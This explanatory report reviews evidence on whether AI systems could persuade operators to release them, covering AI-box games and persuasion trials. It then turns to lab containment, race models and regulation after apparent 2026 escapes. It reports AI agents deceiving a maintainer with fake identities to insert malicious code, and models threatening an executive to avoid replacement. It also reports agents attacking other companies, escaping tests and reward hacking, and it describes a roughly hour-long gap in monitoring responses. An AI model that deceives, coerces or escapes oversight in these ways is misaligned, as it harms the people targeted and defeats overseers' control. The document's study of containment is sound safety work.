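Most evidence on whether a system could act through its operators comes from games and controlled trials, and the escapes of 2026 add little. The games and trials measure three different outcomes. A person may change her opinion, for example about a tax, follow bad advice, whether or not she believes it, or break a rule she knows she should keep, as when a gatekeeper plugs in the network cable.

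Researchers have mostly measured opinions, because questionnaires are cheap and harmless. Containment depends much more on whether operators follow bad advice or break rules. A change in opinion is a poor predictor of either, since someone can come to think that an AI deserves more freedom and still not connect it to a network.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure that nothing a boxed AI typed could make them release it. No such AI existed, so he offered to play one himself in a private text chat of at least two hours. He would pay his opponent, the gatekeeper, $10 for keeping him in until the end. He played against Nathan Russell on those terms in March and against David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both released him.

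After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it:

- The AI player may lie, and may make threats within the story, but may not offer real money or any other real inducement.
- Only a voluntary release counts. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting him to accept a dangerous blueprint.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
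- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that it has supplied one.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from real friends.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he won one and lost two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. Both losses came in games with large real-world stakes.

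Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that he set no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Both men won many of their games, but not all.

Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins from 2013, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the gatekeeper could no longer type "k" after every message or browse the web during the game. As the AI, Tuxedage relied on a prepared script and emotional pressure, and afterward asked $300 for any further game plus $450 for a win. Tuxedage also reported three losses that year. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes another win as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account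 of losing.

Nobody knows how often the AI player wins, because there is no register of games and players may be less likely to write up uneventful ones. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a sceptical essay, puts it at about half the time. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that the AI's victories were the exception. He at first believed that only two people had won as the AI, which is hard to reconcile with Corwin's record.

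### What a single release can refute

Yudkowsky would play only people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and could not imagine how it might persuade them to release it. He chose them because they claimed there was no chance of anyone persuading them, and a single release is enough to refute that claim. If such a person gives in to a human after two hours, feeling certain is not much protection against persuasion.

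Yudkowsky's games show that people can't be certain of resisting persuasion, but they don't establish how likely persuasion is to succeed. Even if he had drawn his five opponents at random, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Babcock and colleagues concluded from the games that above some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not have two-way conversations with anyone. This is a sensible precaution, but the games can't show what that level is, because a human played the AI every time.

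The players were also volunteers. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, could not imagine what arguments might work and was curious to find out. Another gatekeeper who lost was certain from the start that a real superintelligence could break out. People who find the idea silly, or who would repeat "no" for two hours, may never sign up.

Critics also object that the gatekeeper has to stay and listen. An AI player might win by being so unpleasant that the gatekeeper wants the game to end, or by producing arguments too long to check in the time allowed. A real gatekeeper could leave and consult a colleague the next day, but may also read a system's output for months.

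The low stakes could bias the result either way. Releasing a person who is pretending to be an AI does no serious harm, so a gatekeeper who gives in loses only $10 and some pride. The sceptical essay imagines Yudkowsky imprisoned for tax evasion, and suggests that the world would look different if captives could talk their way out in a few hours. However, a prisoner has little to offer a guard and an AI player has nothing real to offer, while a real AI system might have the cure it promises.

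The biggest problem with these experiments is their secrecy. Yudkowsky withheld transcripts because he expected anyone who read one to say that the winning argument would not have worked on them, and to learn nothing. A reader of pinkgothic's account did react this way, promptly replying that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether an argument would work outside the game. For instance, the AI player might have persuaded the gatekeeper that a reported release would make people take AI risk more seriously. That would be real persuasion, but the argument would not help a real AI. At least one person who read the log of SoundLogic's game confirmed that the players followed the rules, which is some reassurance about cheating.

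The games therefore support the modest conclusion that some people who expect to hold out against a determined human persuader will give in. They are still the only experiments that measure whether a gatekeeper decides to open the box.

### Trials that measure opinion

Controlled trials replace the human actor with a language model and the volunteer gatekeeper with a paid member of the public. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a few personal facts about its opponents, it was more likely than a human debater to increase their agreement with its side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that personal tailoring and larger models mattered less than filling the conversation with facts. Language models are not more persuasive than people in every comparison,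 and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that results vary substantially and that context explains much of the variation.

Those early trials mostly compared models with ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with much stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A control group discussed a topic unrelated to politics.

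| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the main analysis of the first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

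The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference. A persuader who made more false claims was hardly more likely to seem like a liar.

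This is useful for containment because a simple program can shorten and delay a system's messages without understanding them. The limits that Armstrong and Yampolskiy proposed for other reasons would probably also weaken open persuasion, but they would not remove it, since the slowed AI kept about 70% of its effect.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. That is fairly reassuring about elections, but less so about gatekeepers, who may already have released the system by the time they change their minds. SoundLogic, on reflection after the game, no longer stood by the decision to release Tuxedage.

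### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A contained system would have more than 14 minutes to persuade someone, but it might have to hide what it was doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was instructed to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

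The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) The quiet persuasion had less effect partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject. But even among those who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

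These results are evidence against the idea that a system could slowly win over its operators while helping them with something else. A model that discusses only software with its operator has few natural openings to bring up its own release. However, the mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, and Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained. The trial also measured views on only one policy, and it did not test steering like the delivery company's, which did not depend on changing anyone's opinion.

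### Following bad advice

Quizzes are convenient for studying bad advice because the researchers know the right answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid some to answer quiz questions correctly and others to talk the quiz takers into a particular answer, right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was the persuader in half of the conversations. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

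When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when paid human persuaders did. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so persuasion accounts for only some of these wrong answers. In every 100 answers, Claude changed roughly 15 from right to wrong, and the human persuaders about eight. A second study found that DeepSeek v3 was overall no more persuasive than people, but was better at arguing for wrong answers.

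Participants partly learned to resist Claude's false arguments. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the human persuaders' success did not change. Participants who had firmly rejected one of Claude's false arguments became less likely to follow Claude afterward. This learning may offer some protection against a system that lies often, but it might not help against one that gives good advice until the answer that matters.

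Whether people learn to judge an assistant by its track record depends heavily on whether they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that had been always right, sometimes right or always wrong on the first four. When participants learned the correct answer after each question, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the track record made no reliable difference.

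Operators quickly find out when some kinds of work are bad. They see that a program does not run, and they can check Friday's forecast on Saturday. A hidden defect like the one in the dam software gives no such feedback until it is too late, so an operator would have no bad experience to learn from. Jones and colleagues give little reason to think that she would sense the problem without one.

Distrusting a system does not always stop people from following its bad advice. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people set up security on a computer with help from a chatbot that sometimes gave bad advice. Most of those who came to distrust it still followed at least one piece of that advice. One participant, a fierce critic of chatbots, accepted its bad advice about the firewall, though this person would have appeared safe on a questionnaire about trust.

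Results are mixed when the decision involves real money. In a further trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no change in behavior when people talked to ChatGPT-5.5 or another person about how to split a possible £97 lottery prize with a charity. The larger sum may have made people harder to persuade. They were also getting advice on a decision rather than facing a fundraiser with a target.

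Google DeepMind ran a broader test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could change both beliefs and behavior in decisions about policy, money and health. The results differed by subject and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A monitor that counts such tactics in a contained system's messages could therefore flag ineffective attempts and miss effective ones.

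### Getting someone to open the door

The trials of advice most resemble a gatekeeper's situation when the decision is about access. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions with an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's files. When it had one, the assistant achieved it 65% of the time. Some people might have made the same choice without pressure, and no rule forbade them to grant access. A second, weaker model that privately warned users about manipulation cut the figure to 30%.

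In July 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a real gatekeeper during the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions online. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a public software project whose maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run harmful code.

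The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was apparently trying to complete its task. AISI cannot say to what extent the agent understood that the people were real.

The episode shows that a current model will try to trick a gatekeeper without being told to. It is much weaker evidence on whether gatekeepers will resist. These attempts failed, but most came from a single run of activity, and AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases. The maintainer was also a stranger with no reason to trust the agent. An operator who had worked with it for a year might have been easier to persuade.

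Coercion is even less well tested. In simulated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to expose a fictional executive's secret. Because no real person was threatened, the tests could measure whether a model would make a threat but not whether a person would give in.

### Attachment

A person may also take a system's side even if the system hasn't tried to persuade anyone. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a model built for conversation, used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), he began to suspect while talking with the model that it was sentient, then became convinced and went public. Google dismissed him, saying he had violated its data security policies.

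This is a single case, but Lemoine was almost exactly the kind of operator who matters here, a member of staff whose job was to examine a model. After he formed a view about the model's inner life, his employer concluded that he had broken its rules. LaMDA was far less capable than current models, and Lemoine went public but did not release it, which would have been a much bigger step. A gatekeeper with the same belief, though, might think it wrong in itself to keep the model contained, and training her to spot tricks would not help if she had not been tricked.

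*Artificial Influence* also mentions Xiaoice, a social chatbot that has convinced some users that it is human, and argues that a chatbot's owner could exploit such trust. Ordinary helpfulness may have a similar but milder effect. Participants in the donation trial rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. Tuxedage advised gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI at all costs, though this is harder to keep up for years than for a two-hour session.

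### What nobody has measured

These trials mostly tested members of the public or students, none of whom had trained to operate a contained system. Training probably helps. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned how language models work by playing the part of one were less likely to give in to an AI's persuasion. But expertise may offer only limited protection. The debaters practiced for hours against the AI that had beaten them and still could not match it, though they were learning to persuade rather than to resist.

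The longest trial lasted eight weeks and used brief, restrained messages. Nobody has measured what happens when an operator works closely with the same system for a year, relies on it for her results, and has to decide whether it should get more access.

The models tested are also out of date. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, and even the trials from 2026 did not include the newest models, such as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. It is unclear how much this matters. If models persuade mainly by supplying more claims, their persuasiveness may have a ceiling, because a person can read only so much in 14 minutes. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI about four points, but going from 37 to 110 might gain little if nobody could take them in. However, trials of present models cannot rule out that a more capable system might find a better method, such as working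 out which one argument would move a particular person.

A trial could at least measure the missing outcome directly. A laboratory could recruit 600 people who already do security or review work and train them as operators. Each would spend eight weeks using a contained model for real tasks, under a rule never to connect the machine to the network without a colleague's signature. The model would have a hidden goal of getting connected for 300 operators, chosen at random, and no such goal for the rest. The network cable would lead to a decoy network, and anyone who broke the rule would lose a large bonus. The operators would agree in advance that the study might involve deception, but would not be told where.

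The researchers would record opinions, compliance and rule-breaking separately. In a weekly questionnaire, operators would say whether they thought the model deserved more access. The model would occasionally give advice that the researchers knew was wrong, and only some operators would learn of the mistake. The decoy network would record who plugged in the cable. The researchers could then check whether the operators whose opinions had changed were the ones who broke the rule.

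With groups of this size, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rule-breaking from 1% to 5%. If none of the 300 operators facing the hidden goal broke the rule, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate among similar operators over eight weeks was below 1%. A rate just below 1% might still be too high for a large team. A follow-up could test whether short, slow messages or a model that warns the operator would lower the rate.

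The developer would have to repeat the trial for each new generation of models, and both the operators and the model might suspect that it was a test. The trial would be most informative with the strongest model available, but the developer would then have to give that model a reason to get out and rely on the container to hold it.

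## Whether research rules are kept when they are costly

When a developer stops a training run, it loses time to its rivals. Sceptics therefore expect that once a race gets close, developers will keep only the rules that barely slow them down. A small mathematical model from 2013 illustrates this reasoning. However, OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced work twice in 2026, which is some evidence against the sceptics' view.

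### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

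A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, while if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε of risk to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

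s = µ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives complete safety. If the capabilities turn out to be 1.6 and 1.2, and both teams know it, the weaker team will give up any amount of safety to win, because it gets nothing from its rival's success. Without precautions it would score 1.2. The stronger team has to match that score, which limits its safety level to 0.4 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger one would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

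The table applies the formulas from the paper to this case and three variations, averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same with a third team | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, enmity halved | 0% | 19% | 23% |
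| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

In the last row, skill matters little compared with cutting corners, so both teams cut many corners. Less enmity between teams never makes the outcome worse. Adding teams usually does, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

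The surprising result is that teams are always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for their models, which puts them much nearer the right-hand column. The result doesn't imply that they should hide everything, because it concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of safeguards, and the paper warns that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

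The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in July OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. It also assumes that safety benefits a team only by avoiding disaster. A comment on LessWrong's *AI arms race* objects that developers have some reason to make their systems safe because an unsafe system may not work well. This applies to the reward hacking in the 2026 incidents, since an agent that spends days trying to fool a scorer is not doing the task it was given.

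The same discussion suggests adding a government regulator to the model. Suppose the regulator requires both teams in the earlier example to keep their safety at 0.8 or above. The weaker team can then score at most 0.4, so the stronger team wins with complete safety and a score of 0.6. But if the rule binds only the stronger team, and that team keeps its safety at exactly 0.8, it scores 0.8, and the weaker team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is again about 60%, and the only difference is that the less capable team wins.

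### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence from smaller runs.

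OpenAI had another reason to be careful after August 7, when it decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and many Astra jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to better-protected environments. Staff moved safety and alignment work first.

After the escape of September 20, which apparently did little harm, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In June, staff had let a run continue even though agents taking a hacking test were using an internal service to communicate. By September, the company evidently needed less reason to stop than it had in June.

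OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Since the July attack, it has rebuilt much of its research infrastructure to run each job in a virtual machine with limited files and tools, and to block the training clusters' internet access at both the network and cloud-service levels. The company's strongest models continually attack these barriers to find flaws, but OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot guarantee they will stop a more capable model.

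Outside testing supports that caution. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

Under the August rules, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the central system halts its output within 35 seconds.

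An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitoring system first detected it, without anyone breaking a rule. At the pace of the July attack, one action every 12 seconds, the agent could perform about 300 actions in that time.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the flagged process as halting immediately if staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's August wording was weaker, and left the staff to do the pausing. In November, however, OpenAI described an automatic pause for any run in which a model reaches the real internet. If it works, this removes most of the hour's delay for the most obvious kind of escape. The automatic shutdown in September was supposed to do much the same and failed.

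### What the precautions cost

Babcock and colleagues predicted that competing developers would accept containment that slowed their work but not containment that multiplied its cost. OpenAI's figures fit this prediction. Monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing used to run models and generate their output). If the monitors shared a fixed set of chips with the models, a 30-day run limited by inference would take 36 days, a real burden but far less than a tenfold increase.

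The 20% figure applies only to the monitored work, and OpenAI warns that it varies widely between jobs. It also excludes the engineers' time and the idle weeks. The two announced pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, though neither stopped all of the company's research. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no sum. The delay to its largest run may have cost more than the monitoring.

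At these costs, OpenAI's precautions still belong to the middle grade of containment. The record contains no evidence that a leading developer would accept the heavy grade, such as running its models under encryption at a thousand times the cost. But the cost a developer will accept can change. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing runs that used tools, although it could have done so for roughly what it pays now, and its view of the danger has changed much more than the price.

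Other developers have made promises that would be expensive to keep. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that such policies share, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the developer has suitable protections. The policies also commonly set times for testing and provide for internal and external oversight, though METR stresses that each policy is different.

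Anthropic weakened its version of this commitment in February 2026 and now promises to delay certain models only if it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong protections. In the race model, these are the two situations in which a team can be careful without giving up its chance of winning, because a team with a large lead can still win and a team with careful rivals has no need to cut corners. The promise is therefore believable, but it covers only the situations where keeping it would least hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

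OpenAI has instead asked governments to change the incentives. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for the leading laboratories to act jointly and for governments to help them monitor one another and coordinate. The model supports this approach, since a common minimum protects careful laboratories from careless ones. The position also suits OpenAI's interests, because the company has already paid for its safeguards and would like its rivals to do the same.

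### What European law can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers so far. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, which might well exceed the cost of a short pause.

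The Commission's AI Office, which can impose fines, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it sent the requests after it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

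In November the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal cases in December, though the decision might slip into January.

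The companies may have a defense, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The argument is plausible, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

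Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is debatable whether a test becomes "real-world" because the model has broken out of it. The exemption should be harder to claim if the model was already on sale when its developer tested it.

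If the lawyers who favor the broad exemption are right, the Act applies to a model only once somebody sells it or puts it into use, so it would not cover most of the period in which developers rely on containment. The threat of blocking a model's sale also does not deter a developer who never meant to sell it.

The EU may struggle to check what companies tell it even if the law applies. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic alone searched 141,006 test runs for its review of the summer's incidents, far more than 36 people could read. An open letter summarized by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking how much computing a developer used.

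### California's law and the White House accord

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As signed, the law lets the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

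This turns a published promise into a legal duty, which is considerably better than a promise the company can ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both SB 53 and the European rules, covers the models the company releases, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July attack looks like such a case, but a company that chooses the scope of its own duties has considerable control over what it can be penalized for. The maximum penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a $100 million training run.

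The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

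The auditors may start work a month before there are common standards to audit against, which is a little odd. Good auditors could still use that month to find out what each company does. It matters more whether they can publish their findings or stop a run, and whether a company that ignores them faces consequences. A voluntary accord gives the government no power to fine a company that misses a deadline, though the embarrassment may matter to companies that also want government contracts.

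The accord could still reassure each company about its rivals, which European and Californian law does less directly. If all six hire competent auditors, each will have better evidence that the others are paying for safeguards. In the race model, a common minimum works only if the teams believe that it binds everyone. An auditor who reported on safeguards without revealing capabilities would be especially useful, given the model's finding about knowledge of rivals' capabilities.

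### Whether staff can object

Staff see a company's work every day, while outside inspectors see it only occasionally, so rules depend heavily on whether staff can report a problem without losing their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give different reasons for the dismissals in the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem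 was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether the researchers were dismissed for breaching confidentiality or for criticizing the company. A company that tests dangerous models has legitimate secrets, including the weaknesses of its containers, and a researcher can mishandle them while acting in good faith. A company can also easily cite confidentiality when it dismisses someone for inconvenient criticism. Both explanations could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have enforced less strictly against someone else.

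The effect on their colleagues may be much the same whichever account is right. Suppose an engineer thinks a test should stop and wants to show an outside evaluator why. She knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator, but not exactly where they went wrong, so she may say nothing. The company could reduce this problem by stating precisely what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside management hear appeals.

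As signed, SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to deal with it. The list does not include evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who wants to keep the law's protection would have to go to her managers or the government, even if an evaluator would understand the problem sooner.

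Later that month, METR examined OpenAI's systems and announced flaws in them, so the dismissals did not end outside scrutiny. This is reassuring about METR's access, but it is weaker evidence about whether staff still tell METR where to look.

### Whether the rules or the failures changed conduct

The strongest evidence that written rules influenced OpenAI is its treatment of Astra. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. On August 7, OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra was that capable, and it could have put off the expense of safeguards by disputing that evidence. Instead, it tightened its monitoring that day, before announcing on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold.

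The September pause is also evidence in favor of the rules. OpenAI stopped its best models for 11 days, even though the escape was minor and its rivals were still training. A crude reading of the race model would have predicted a quick repair and no pause.

But the same framework was already in force in May, June and July, when staff saw repeated warnings and the runs continued. In August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its changes, so nobody can tell whether the Astra finding alone would have led to a pause. Most of the other safeguards came after the failures they address. The wider monitoring and the work to isolate training from the internet followed the July attack, and OpenAI added further safeguards after the September escape. On September 28, while its own training was still paused, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documents for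 frontier training runs.

Stopping may also have been the less damaging choice for OpenAI by then. After July the company faced questions from regulators, a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident and much bad publicity. Another serious break-in could have hurt it far more than losing a few weeks of training. If so, the pauses are evidence that a developer will stop when it has just had a public disaster, but they do not show that it would stop at other times. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the advice of the internal safety group, and the company can rewrite the framework.

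It would be a harder test if a developer reached one of its own stopping conditions with no recent incident, little public attention and a rival close behind. The August decision about Astra is the closest case, but it came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On the evidence so far, the failures seem to have done more than the rules to make OpenAI stop. The rules probably helped determine what OpenAI did next, because they already specified which capability was a concern and what kind of safeguard it required.

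### What the rules do not reach

A central stop system works only on computers that its owner controls. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer cannot then halt the copies or require users to monitor them. The Commission could restrict the model's sale in Europe, but it could not delete copies already downloaded. Someone could train one of those copies further to attack computers without a review board, alerts or a container.

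Many developers are also outside the agreements. All six companies in the White House accord are American, and a small group with little revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties of SB 53. The EU is trying to extend the rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI.

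The race model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes developers that are far behind less of a concern. If the leading team has a capability of 1.6 and an unregulated outsider has 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still win by 0.6 to 0.5. Under this assumption, rules that bind only the leading companies can work while their lead is large, but they become harder to keep as outsiders catch up. In practice, an AI system well behind the frontier could still break into a poorly defended hospital network, and the person running it might never have agreed to any rules.
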